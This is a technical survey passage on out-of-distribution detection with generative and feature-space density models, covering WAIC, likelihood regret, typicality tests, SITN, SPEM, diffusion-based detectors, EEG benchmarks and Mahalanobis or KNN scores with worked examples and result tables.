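Choi and colleagues proposed a score based on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC). They train several models on the same data from different starting weights and compute

s(x) = −E_θ[log p_θ(x)] + Var_θ[log p_θ(x)],

where the mean and variance are taken over the models. The models should agree on inputs like their training data and disagree elsewhere, so the variance should raise the scores of OOD inputs.

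Suppose an ID image has an average score of 7,000 nats, with a standard deviation of 10 across the models, and a smooth OOD image has an average of 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. Their WAIC scores are 7,100 and 7,500, so the OOD image correctly ranks as more unusual. However, the formula adds nats to squared nats, so the ranking depends on the unit. In nats per dimension, with 3,072 values per image, the variances are almost zero. The WAIC scores become 2.28 and 1.63, so the OOD image wrongly ranks as less unusual, as it does without the variance term.

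The results also depend on the type of model. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) lists an AUROC of 76.0% for WAIC with Glow models on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues got 33.2% with five continuous flows. Their models disagreed about as much on ID images as on OOD images, perhaps because continuous flows give much more stable likelihoods than Glow. The ensembles added about 400 hours of computing to the roughly 100 hours for their main comparison.

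Likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed for VAEs in 2020, needs only one model. As Bomatter and colleagues describe it, the method fine-tunes the model on the single input under test and measures how much the likelihood improves:

s(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p(x).

The model should already be close to its best on a familiar input, so tuning it to that input should gain little. Suppose tuning cuts an ID image's code length from 5,000 to 4,990 nats and an OOD image's from 3,500 to 3,300. The regret is the size of this reduction, 10 nats for the ID image and 200 for the OOD image, so it correctly ranks the OOD image as less familiar even though that image has the higher raw likelihood. The method needs no OOD data, but it requires a separate optimisation for every input.

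With enough tuning, a flexible model of whole-number pixel values could give almost any single image a probability near 1. The regret would then be close to −log p(x), the raw score it was meant to replace.

### Typicality and density of states

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues measures how far a score lies from its usual value in either direction. For a batch of M inputs,

s(x₁, …, x_M) = |−(1/M) Σ_m log p(x_m) − H|,

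where H is an estimate of the model's entropy, usually the average of −log p(x) over the training data. With M = 1 this becomes |−log p(x) − H|, the version that later papers use for single inputs. It needs no OOD data and adds almost no computation.

Averaging scores over a batch makes small differences easier to detect. If ID scores have a standard deviation of 400 nats and OOD scores are on average 200 nats lower, one input gives little evidence. The average over 100 ID inputs has a standard deviation of 40 nats, so the same difference is five standard deviations. But this works only if the whole batch comes from one source. One image that scores 2,000 nats too low among 99 ordinary ones lowers the average by just 20 nats.

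For single inputs, the test fails when OOD scores cluster more tightly around H than ID scores do. The OOD inputs then look more typical than most ID inputs, and the AUROC drops below 50%. The test also rejects very simple ID images. When Bomatter and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, simple CIFAR-10 images dominated the 150 that the test ranked as most unusual.

Density of states estimation looks at several statistics at once, because a total can be ordinary when its parts are not. For a flow, the statistics are the log-likelihood, the log-density of the code and the volume term. The method fits a smooth one-dimensional density q_i to the ID values of each statistic T_i and computes

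s(x) = −Σ_i log q_i(T_i(x)).

Suppose a typical ID image has a code term of 6,000 nats and a volume correction of −1,000, for a score of 5,000. An OOD image with 7,000 and −2,000 has the same total, so the typicality test accepts it. Density of states would flag it because both terms are unusual. It needs only ID data and a single pass through the model, but since one of its statistics is the likelihood, it also tends to reject very simple and very complex ID images.

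### Testing a flow's noise

Bomatter and colleagues' method, SITN (May 2026), does not use the likelihood. If a flow fits the ID data well, the 3,072 numbers in an ID image's code should resemble independent draws from N(0,1). SITN checks this with two statistics.

The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the numbers' overall distribution with a Gaussian. With the numbers sorted as z₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ z₍D₎ and Φ(z) the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is below z, it is

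A = −D − Σ_i ((2i − 1)/D) [log Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + log(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))].

The other statistic, C, tests whether the code's numbers are arranged randomly. It is the standard deviation of the code's power spectrum (the strength of each frequency) divided by the spectrum's mean. C should be 1 for Gaussian noise and rises when a few frequencies dominate.

These tests can catch codes that the distance from the origin misses. A code with 1,536 values of +1 and 1,536 of −1 lies exactly √3072 from the origin, in the middle of the Gaussian shell, but A would be very large because Gaussian draws don't take only two values. If Gaussian draws are sorted by size, A is typical but C is large. SITN converts each statistic to its percentile among ID images and uses the larger percentile as the score.

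Bomatter and colleagues compared SITN with the older remedies, training the flows in the same way on each ID dataset. The results are AUROCs in per cent.

| ID / OOD | Likelihood | Complexity | WAIC | Typicality | Density of states | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 10.5 | 78.2 | 33.2 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 49.6 | 61.5 | 45.0 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 67.1 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 95.4 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
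| SVHN / CelebA | 99.9 | 88.4 | 73.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 72.8 | 22.4 | 60.9 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 91.0 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 17.9 | 7.7 | 44.9 | 65.6 | 77.6 | 98.6 |

SITN beat every older remedy on five of the six pairs, and density of states was ahead by 0.1 points on the other. Typicality and density of states largely fixed the SVHN reversals, with little loss where raw likelihood already worked. The complexity correction was much less reliable. Its score also varies between implementations. On CelebA against SVHN it was 7.7% here, but Kim and Yoon measured 80.0% with a different flow.

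On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, snow and JPEG artefacts, SITN averaged 85%, density of states 78%, typicality 69% and raw likelihood 59%. SITN was weakest on reduced contrast, at 60%, where density of states reached 70%. It can also reject ID photographs with plain backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn large constant patches into proper noise.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

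Kim and Yoon's method (February 2026) keeps the likelihood and changes the input. Since OOD images can benefit from low entropy, the method adds random noise to inputs that look unfamiliar. If noise with standard deviation σ is added to inputs from Q, their entropy becomes at least

(d/2) log(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²),

where d is the number of dimensions. When Kim and Yoon added noise to SVHN images alone, the AUROC of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 approached 100% once σ passed about 0.01.

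A real detector has no labels showing which images are OOD, so the method, SPEM, uses a network pretrained on ImageNet to compare the features of each input with those of the training images. SPEM adds noise with σ = 0.4(1 − λ), where λ is the cosine similarity to the closest training image, and then computes the likelihood. An image with λ = 0.95 gets noise with σ = 0.02, and one with λ = 0.7 gets noise with σ = 0.12.

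For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, SPEM raised the AUROC from 2.6% to 99.2%. The complexity correction reached 79.4%, the likelihood ratio 85.1%, and the better of two typicality tests 93.4%. SPEM's lowest AUROC on any of the ten pairs was 92.1%.

SPEM's performance seems to come mostly from the similarity, λ. Used alone as a score, λ matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs. A variant that discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise performed about as well as SPEM, so the flow was mainly measuring how much noise the method had added.

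Kim and Yoon also tried weaker, simulated similarities, with SVHN as the ID data. SPEM then reached AUROCs between 78% and 82%, compared with 76% for similarity alone. But the raw likelihood of the same type of flow reached at least 99.5% on those three pairs. The experiment shows that likelihood can add information to a poor similarity score, and that adding noise can worsen a likelihood score that already worked.

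### Testing batches with a probabilistic circuit

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) tests whole batches. A probabilistic circuit is a network of sums and products that computes an exact probability. Each internal node gives the probability of some subset of the variables, so one pass yields a list of likelihoods, L(x), instead of a single number. The test measures the distance between the average list for the batch and the average that the circuit predicts for ID data,

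Δ = ‖(1/T) Σ_t L(x_t) − μ‖,

where T is the batch size. The expected average μ and the threshold both come from the circuit itself, so the test needs no ID data after training.

In the experiments, a circuit was trained on one class of a dataset, and every other class was treated as OOD. The table gives the percentage of batches that each test rejected, averaged over five tabular datasets. The target rejection rate for ID batches was 5%.

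| Batch size | Circuit: OOD rejected | Circuit: ID rejected | Typicality: OOD rejected | Typicality: ID rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 11.9 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 71.6 | 6.5 | 35.2 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 98.7 | 8.6 | 60.8 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 17.8 | 85.1 | 75.3 |

For batches of ten inputs, the circuit test had an FPR of 28.4% at a TPR of 93.5%, while typicality had an FPR of 64.8% at a TPR of 95.2%. On single inputs, the circuit test was no better than guessing.

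Large batches cause false alarms because no circuit fits its data perfectly. The threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but the model's error stays the same size, so a large enough batch of ID data will exceed the threshold. With a better model, this takes a larger batch. With MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, the circuit test rejected 17.8% of ID batches of 1,000. At the full 28 × 28 pixels, which are harder to model, it rejected 82.3%. So far, the method works only for discrete variables.

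### Diffusion models

For diffusion models, *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* proposed a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio, which performed comparably to the best generative detectors of 2023. Many other detectors use the reconstruction error instead. They add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original.

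Javid and colleagues show that reconstruction error has a weakness similar to likelihood's. For an ideal denoiser, the average OOD error minus the average ID error equals the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, plus a mismatch term that is never negative. If OOD images are easy enough to denoise, their average error is lower than that of ID images.

Suppose that ID inputs are the numbers −1 and +1, equally often, and an OOD input is 0. Under heavy noise, the noisy versions of −1 and +1 overlap almost completely, so the denoiser predicts something close to 0. Its squared error is then nearly 1 for ID inputs and nearly 0 for the OOD input. However, the prediction is most sensitive near 0, where a small change in the noisy value can change which ID value is more likely. With noise of standard deviation 1, the best prediction for a noisy value x is tanh(x), whose slope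 is 1 at 0 and 0.42 at ±1. The OOD input therefore tends to be detectable by its high sensitivity.

DUO (November 2026) combines both signals. It measures the reconstruction error, then nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how strongly an intermediate layer of the network responds. After rescaling both measurements to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID images, it computes

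s(x) = γ z_R(x) + (1 − γ) z_J(x),

where z_R is the reconstruction error, z_J is the sensitivity and γ is a weight between 0 and 1.

Javid and colleagues tested DUO on all 12 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. Its AUROC averaged 89.7%, compared with 83.8% for EigenScore, the next best diffusion detector. With Glow models, typicality averaged 70.1%, WAIC 69.8% and density of states 69.3%. The plain complexity correction did not improve detection with a diffusion model's likelihood, where AUROC averaged 58.4% without the correction and 57.6% with it.

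DUO took 0.28 seconds per image, against 9.48 for EigenScore. Its AUROC was 98.6% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 54.4% for CIFAR-100 against CelebA, which is close to guessing. Each test used 500 ID and 500 OOD images, so an AUROC near 50% has a standard error of almost 2 points. On larger images, DUO separated human faces from animal faces with an AUROC of 99.9%.

The comparison leaves out SITN. DUO's published figures are higher than SITN's for CIFAR-10 against both SVHN (98.6% vs. 94.6%) and CelebA (87.2% vs. 67.1%), but the two papers used different models and test samples, so this is only weak evidence that DUO is better.

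### Remedies that need more than ID data

WAIC, likelihood regret, typicality, density of states, SITN and the circuit test need only in-distribution data. The complexity correction also needs a suitable compressor. Serrà and colleagues expect one to exist for audio and text, but Bomatter and colleagues consider the need for one a severe limitation for less standard kinds of data.

The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues needs hand-made corruptions, and preferably some OOD examples for choosing the corruption rate μ, though simulated examples can be used when no real ones are available. Its background model is trained only on corrupted ID data, although Bomatter and colleagues say that ratio methods require one trained on OOD data. For genomes, Ren and colleagues chose μ using bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested on bacteria discovered later, and a laboratory could do the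 same. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they chose μ using grey versions of CIFAR-10 images, and it is less obvious why a rate that suits those should suit house numbers.

DUO chooses its layer and the weight γ using ID images that have been rotated or turned upside down. This works if orientation matters in the ID data. Satellite photographs have no natural "up", so a rotated one is still a normal image, and a layer that distinguishes it from the original may be useless for detecting OOD images.

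SPEM needs no OOD examples, but it uses a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes many of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. Its results may not carry over to medical scans or other images unlike those in ImageNet.

In each case, the extra data amount to a guess about how OOD inputs will differ from ID inputs. If the guess is wrong, detection may be poor, and ID data alone can't reveal this.

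### Brain recordings

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested several remedies on electroencephalography (EEG) data, which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their main dataset contains recordings from more than 2,300 people. They trained on two-second segments and created OOD inputs by altering test segments to mimic accidental errors, such as using the wrong filter or plugging electrodes into the wrong sockets. None of the methods had access to OOD data. The table shows some of the AUROCs, in per cent, with the classifier's top probability for comparison.

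| Change to the recording | Top probability | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz, not 100 Hz | 38.3 | 14.3 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 98.9 |
| About 10% of channels shuffled | 54.9 | 60.7 | 52.1 | 54.3 | 75.4 |
| Different reference electrode (Cz) | 51.7 | 95.0 | 93.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz removed | 51.4 | 47.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 60.4 |
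| Frequencies above 15 Hz removed | 51.1 | 1.6 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 99.0 |

The likelihood reversal occurs here too. Removing high frequencies makes a signal smoother, and almost all segments altered this way had higher likelihoods than the originals. Completely flat segments had the highest likelihoods. More training data made the raw likelihood worse at detecting the change in sampling rate. Typicality and density of states corrected the strong reversals but performed close to chance on the subtler changes.

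SITN had the highest AUROC for every change in this dataset. In a second dataset, density of states slightly outperformed it on changes of reference electrode and on some other severe changes. Two of SITN's three authors wrote the benchmark. Most of the changes affect the signal's frequencies, which may favor SITN because it examines a spectrum.

Bomatter and Gouk also measured whether detection helped a classifier that labels recordings as normal or abnormal. Its accuracy was 80.5% on unaltered segments and 67.5% on an equal mixture of unaltered segments and ones with the wrong sampling rate. Using SITN to reject inputs raised accuracy on the mixture to 80.7%, but left about half of it unclassified. Rejecting inputs for which the classifier's top probability was low raised accuracy only to 69.3%. Using both methods raised it to 84.1%, because rejecting by top probability also removed difficult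 ID segments.

In a smaller experiment with natural differences between people, they trained on data from one person who imagined moving the left or right hand, then tested on that person and eight others. SITN was the only method that clearly separated the training participant from everyone else. The classifier did considerably worse on six of the other eight, but better on the remaining two. A strict SITN threshold would have rejected those two as well.

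## Measuring likelihood on learned features instead of pixels

Pixel likelihoods depend heavily on fine detail that has little to do with what an image shows. An alternative is to measure density on the output of a network that has already learned to recognise content:

1. Take a pretrained encoder φ, such as an image classifier without its last layer, and keep its weights fixed.
2. Compute the features z = φ(x) of the ID training inputs, typically 512 to 2,048 numbers per image.
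3. Fit a density model p(z) to these features.
4. Score a new input by −log p(φ(x)), and reject it if the score is above the threshold.

The density model serves the same purpose as the marginal in a VIB. But a VIB's encoder and marginal are trained together, and the penalty on the rate pushes the encoder towards codes to which the marginal assigns high density. Here the density model has to fit the features as the encoder produces them. The advantage is that one can use a large encoder that someone else trained, and fitting the density can't harm the classifier.

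A pretrained encoder also outputs a single point instead of a distribution over codes, so an OOD input can't get a low score by having a wide distribution. If a VIB gives all inputs equally wide distributions, its rate ranks them by the average of −log m(z), much as a feature likelihood does.

### One Gaussian per class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted one Gaussian to the features of each class. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, and all classes share a covariance matrix Σ. For d features,

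−log p(z|c) = ½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) + ½ log det Σ + (d/2) log 2π.

The last two terms are the same for every input and class, so dropping them doesn't change the ranking. What remains is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread of the training features in each direction. The score uses the closest class:

s(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Suppose two features have variances of 1 and 0.01 within each class. An input 2 units from the nearest mean along the first feature scores 4, while an input 1 unit away along the second scores 100. A threshold of 10 accepts the first input and rejects the second.

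If each class has its own covariance Σ_c, the term ½ log det Σ_c varies, and the distance alone no longer determines the density. For example, a single feature might have a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 10 in class B. An input 2 units from A's mean then has a squared distance of 4, and an input 10 units from B's mean has a squared distance of 1. Apart from the shared constant, their negative log-densities are 2 and 0.5 + log 10 ≈ 2.8. The second input has a smaller Mahalanobis distance but also a lower density. Mukhoti and colleagues fit a separate covariance to each class and threshold the density, so their score includes this term.

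For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, Lee and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 45.5% and an AUROC of 93.9% for the plain distance, compared with 67.5% and 89.9% for the top probability. They cut the FPR95 to 3.6% by nudging each image slightly in the direction that lowers its score and combining distances from several layers. Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020) point out in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* that Lee and colleagues chose the size of the nudge using part of the target OOD set, which a real user wouldn't have.

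The distance works much better with some encoders than with others. On NINCO, an OOD set for ImageNet classifiers, Müller and Hein (*Mahalanobis++*, 2025) measured an FPR95 of 31.3% with one vision transformer and 58.2% with another that classified images more accurately. They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors, ‖z‖. The lengths of Gaussian features would vary little in so many dimensions, but the second network's varied widely. Short vectors got low scores, whether the input was ID or OOD. Single-colour images tend to activate a network weakly and produce short vectors, so very simple images can pass this detector too.

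To fix this, they replace z with z/‖z‖ before fitting and scoring. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD sets, this cut the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. The second transformer had failed 10 of 17 tests on simple artificial images, where failing means an FPR95 of 10% or more. After normalization, it passed all of them. Only three models got worse, two of them from a training recipe that already produced nearly Gaussian features.

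### Kernels, neighbours and flows

A kernel density estimate doesn't assume Gaussian classes. It places a small bump, the kernel K, on each of N training features and averages them:

p̂(z) = (1/N) Σ_i K(z − z_i).

The density estimate fails to separate the classes if the kernel is too wide, and gives almost no density even to new ID inputs if it is too narrow. In hundreds of dimensions, the training features are usually too sparse for any width to work well. Erdil and colleagues therefore fit a one-dimensional estimate to each channel of the network and combine the results with a logistic regression, which they train to distinguish ID images from adversarially altered copies.

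For a network trained on CIFAR-100, this gave an FPR95 of 3.7% against photographs of scenes, compared with 28.5% for kernel estimates on whole layers. One-dimensional Gaussians reached 5.1%, so most of the gain came from treating channels separately. Against SVHN, the Gaussians did better than the kernels, at 12.0% compared with 17.5%. The method also works for networks that aren't classifiers, such as ones that label regions of brain scans, where it detected scans from other sources or of another type with AUROCs from 89% to 97%.

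These FPR95s are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues. Both papers use top probability to tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN with the same pretrained networks, and both report an AUROC of 89.88%, but their FPR95s are 67.5% and 25.8%. The papers may have fixed the acceptance rate for different groups of inputs.

KNN uses a simpler score, the distance r from z to its k-th nearest training feature. This distance also gives a rough density estimate. A ball of radius r around z contains k of the N training features, so the density there is about k/(N V r^d), where V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. The negative logarithm of this density is d log r plus a constant, so it ranks inputs in the same order as r. KNN needs no labels or training, but it must store the training features.

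Normalizing flows can model features with the same formula they use for pixels. In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) trained a small flow for one pass over the ImageNet features. The flow detected images of textures as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 98.2%, 7.8 points above the previous best.

### Getting a likelihood from a diffusion model

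A diffusion model learns to remove noise from features at every noise level t, from 0 (none) to 1 (almost pure noise). In doing so it learns ∇ log p_t(z), the direction in which the density of noisy features rises fastest. Adding noise moves each feature vector at random, but there is also a deterministic motion, the probability flow, that gives the same distribution at every t:

dz/dt = F(z, t) = f(z, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log p_t(z).

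Here f describes how the noising process shrinks the features, and g describes how fast it adds noise. Following this equation from t = 0 to t = 1 carries a feature vector to a point z(1) in a simple Gaussian. The path is reversible, so a change-of-variables formula applies, as in a normalizing flow:

log p₀(z(0)) = log p₁(z(1)) + ∫₀¹ ∇·F(z(t), t) dt.

The divergence ∇·F measures how fast neighbouring paths spread apart, and its integral replaces the log-determinant. A numerical solver follows the path in small steps. Computing the divergence exactly would take a separate derivative for every feature, so the usual method estimates it by averaging vᵀJv over random vectors v, where J is the matrix of derivatives of F.

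Suppose a single ID feature follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The flow has to stretch this into a standard Gaussian, so it carries z = 0.5 to 1, where −log p₁ is 1.42 nats. The divergence adds up to log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats along the path, and subtracting this gives a score of 0.73 nats. The normalizing flow f(x) = 2x gives the same score at this point.

### Diffusion models on ImageNet features

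*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) first confirmed that detection depends on whether likelihood is measured on pixels or learned features. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. A model trained on the features of a ResNet-18 classifier largely corrected this error.

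Their main experiment used ImageNet-1K as the ID data and OpenImage-O (varied photographs), Textures, iNaturalist (photographs of species) and ImageNet-O as the OOD sets. The density model was a fully connected network with 12 residual blocks. With features from the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it had an FPR95 of 21.6% and an AUROC of 96.0% on OpenImage-O, 25.2% and 94.3% on Textures, 4.4% and 99.1% on iNaturalist, and 40.2% and 91.4% on ImageNet-O.

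The table gives FPR95 / AUROC, in per cent, averaged over the four sets. The class-conditional version also takes the classifier's predicted class as input. ViM, a strong competing method, combines the logits with a measure of how far a feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training features.

| Encoder | Diffusion | Diffusion, class-conditional | Mahalanobis | ViM | KNN |
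|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 22.8 / 95.2 | 17.1 / 96.4 | 19.5 / 96.0 | 18.1 / 96.2 | 39.2 / 92.5 |
| Swin | 43.4 / 91.6 | 42.1 / 92.0 | 40.4 / 92.2 | 31.0 / 94.1 | 38.7 / 92.2 |
| DeiT | 79.4 / 82.9 | 77.9 / 83.8 | 73.2 / 85.0 | 70.0 / 85.3 | 72.2 / 85.5 |
| RepVGG | 65.3 / 82.0 | 64.6 / 83.4 | 59.4 / 86.1 | 50.5 / 87.8 | 51.8 / 87.8 |
| ResNet-50d | 66.8 / 83.2 | 66.2 / 84.1 | 55.7 / 88.3 | 52.6 / 89.2 | 48.3 / 89.7 |
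| BiT | 58.6 / 81.7 | 57.7 / 82.8 | 53.3 / 86.6 | 41.5 / 90.9 | 53.9 / 85.2 |

The class-conditional model was the best detector with ViT, by about one point of FPR95, but it did worse than both Mahalanobis and ViM with every other encoder. The unconditional model, which needs no labels, did worse than Mahalanobis with all six encoders and worse than KNN with five. The last three encoders in the table are convolutional networks, and Ding and colleagues suggest that these networks' larger feature vectors, of 2,048 to 2,560 numbers, may require a bigger density model.

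They also trained density models with randomly chosen settings on the features of DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. The models that fitted held-out ID features better also detected OOD inputs better. Zhang and colleagues showed that this relationship can fail for pixels.

### Diffusion models on a smaller encoder

In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) measured likelihood on the 512 features of a ResNet-18 classifier. They tested the full likelihood and the end-point density, −log p₁(z(1)), which omits the divergence. The OOD sets came from the OpenOOD benchmark, which divides them into near and far by how closely they resemble the ID data. The table again gives FPR95 / AUROC, and its last column shows the competing method with the highest AUROC out of six.

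| ID data, OOD group | Full likelihood | End-point density | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 58.4 / 87.3 | 40.2 / 89.4 | 34.0 / 90.6 (KNN) |
| CIFAR-10, far | 34.0 / 91.7 | 26.8 / 92.5 | 25.1 / 93.5 (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100, near | 62.5 / 76.2 | 64.5 / 75.9 | 55.5 / 81.1 (largest logit) |
| CIFAR-100, far | 53.8 / 79.4 | 56.6 / 78.1 | 52.8 / 82.9 (relative Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet-200, near | 93.1 / 52.2 | 90.7 / 59.1 | 54.8 / 83.7 (top probability with temperature) |
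| ImageNet-200, far | 87.4 / 63.8 | 82.7 / 71.1 | 27.3 / 93.9 (ASH, which prunes features) |

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the full likelihood had an AUROC of 93.3%, compared with 8.3% for Glow on pixels. Järve and colleagues conclude that feature likelihoods are mostly comparable to leading methods. That is fair for AUROC on CIFAR-10, but the gap between feature likelihoods and leading methods is wider for FPR95 on near OOD sets.

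On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the likelihood performed close to chance on near-OOD sets. Even a single Gaussian that treated the features as independent did better, with AUROCs of 70.9% (near) and 77.2% (far). Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or needed more training. The number of classes can't fully explain the result, because Ding and colleagues succeeded on ViT features with a thousand classes.

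Kernel density estimates on all 512 features had AUROCs of only 51% to 61%. Low scores are expected with such sparse data, but the feature scaling or kernel width may have partly contributed, since KNN, which also relies on distances between features, reached 80% to 93%.

### Uniform OOD inputs

Järve and colleagues also give conditions under which the likelihood is the best possible score. Let p_I and p_O be the densities of ID and OOD features. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the ratio

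r(z) = p_O(z) / p_I(z)

gives the lowest possible FPR at every TPR, and therefore the highest AUROC, among all scores computed from z. If OOD features are uniform, p_O is a constant c wherever ID features can occur. Then r(z) = c / p_I(z), which ranks inputs exactly as −log p_I(z) does. The argument extends one that Bishop made for novelty detection in the 1990s. According to *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), many classical detectors, including kernel density estimates, implicitly assume uniform anomalies.

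The result also has a geometric interpretation. Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of ID inputs. A density threshold selects the one with the smallest volume, according to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020). If OOD inputs are uniformly distributed, the share of them inside a region is proportional to its volume, so the smallest region also has the lowest FPR.

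But volume, like density, depends on the coordinates. Suppose a feature z lies between 0 and 1, with density 2z for ID inputs and a uniform density for OOD inputs. Small values are then less likely under the ID density, and the likelihood has an AUROC of 2/3, the best possible. Storing the same feature as u = z² makes the ID density uniform, so every input has the same likelihood and the AUROC falls to 1/2. The OOD density also changes, from uniform to 1/(2√u). The ratio r includes this change and still gives an AUROC of 2/3.

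Multiplying each feature by a constant is harmless, because it changes all densities by the same factor and keeps uniform inputs uniform. Squaring a feature or taking its logarithm changes densities by different factors at different points, so uniform inputs do not stay uniform. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes choosing a representation as largely equivalent to choosing a reference distribution for anomalies. Thresholding −log p(z) therefore amounts to thresholding a likelihood ratio whose background model is uniform in the encoder's coordinates, and training a typical encoder does not make OOD inputs uniform in those coordinates.

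Järve and colleagues hypothesise that some transformation of the features can always make OOD inputs uniform. Such a transformation does exist if the OOD distribution is continuous, but constructing it requires knowing p_O, and with p_O known, r can be computed directly.

Müller and Hein's results suggest that the conditions for optimality often fail in practice. Scaling features to unit length improved detection for 41 of 44 models. Because scaling discards information, it could not have helped if the fitted density had been exact and OOD features had been uniform. They also found heavy tails in the features, which suggests that the Gaussian fit is at least part of the problem.

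### How much depends on the encoder

Ding and colleagues found that changing the encoder usually made more difference than changing the detector. Among encoders trained without labels, the diffusion model's average FPR95 was 80.2% with MAE and 32.2% with DINOv2. On DINOv2 features, FPR95 ranged only from 30.5% to 35.3% across the three label-free detectors. In a medical test with tumour-free tissue as ID and tumours as OOD, the diffusion model's FPR95 was 45.3% with an encoder trained on tissue images and 96.7% with one trained on ordinary photographs.

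Bhuyan (2026) found in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* that different encoders miss different kinds of OOD inputs. The table gives AUROCs, in per cent, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The last OOD set contains CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other damage.

| Encoder | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Damaged CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Diffusion | 97.7 | 84.1 | 90.7 |
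| CLIP | KNN | 93.0 | 91.1 | 92.1 |
| DINOv2 | Diffusion | 86.8 | 96.4 | 56.9 |
| DINOv2 | KNN | 97.8 | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Diffusion | 76.2 | 77.0 | 98.1 |
| ResNet-50 | KNN | 97.0 | 77.5 | 93.6 |

Bhuyan's method combines diffusion models on all three encoders. It converts each likelihood to a percentile among ID inputs and rejects an input if its lowest percentile is too low. The AUROCs were 95.1%, 94.2% and 96.3% on the three sets. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, however, the method reached only 80.6% against SVHN, while KNN on DINOv2 features alone reached 88.1%.

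Some of the changes a model fails to detect can be identified without OOD data. Bhuyan blurred ID images, added noise to them and measured how far their likelihood fell. Ranking six diffusion models by the size of this fall gave exactly the same order as ranking them by AUROC on damaged images. The damage in the two tests was similar, so the fall in likelihood may not predict how well a model detects other changes.

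### When OOD inputs collapse onto ID features

A pretrained encoder, like a VIB's, can make an OOD input indistinguishable from ID inputs, which Mukhoti and colleagues call feature collapse. One remedy is to train the encoder so that distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

K_L d(x, x′) ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ K_U d(x, x′).

The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes to an input from changing its features greatly. Mukhoti and colleagues encourage both with residual connections and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) and *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) combine spectral normalisation with a more elaborate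 output layer, a Gaussian process.

Mukhoti and colleagues found that fitting one Gaussian per class to a network's features was enough to detect out-of-distribution inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, this method had AUROCs of 97.9% against SVHN and 91.3% against CIFAR-100, compared with 94.4% and 89.4% for an ordinary network's softmax entropy. In their Dirty-MNIST experiment, the feature densities of digits and clothing overlapped in two older architectures without residual connections or spectral normalisation, but not in a spectrally normalised ResNet.

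The constraint's lower bound can't hold everywhere, because no continuous function can map all possible images to a smaller number of features and keep every pair distinct. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a suitable distance d is hard to choose for high-dimensional data, and that spectral normalisation uses the ordinary distance between inputs. For images, that is the distance between their pixel values, which is a poor measure of how much their content differs.

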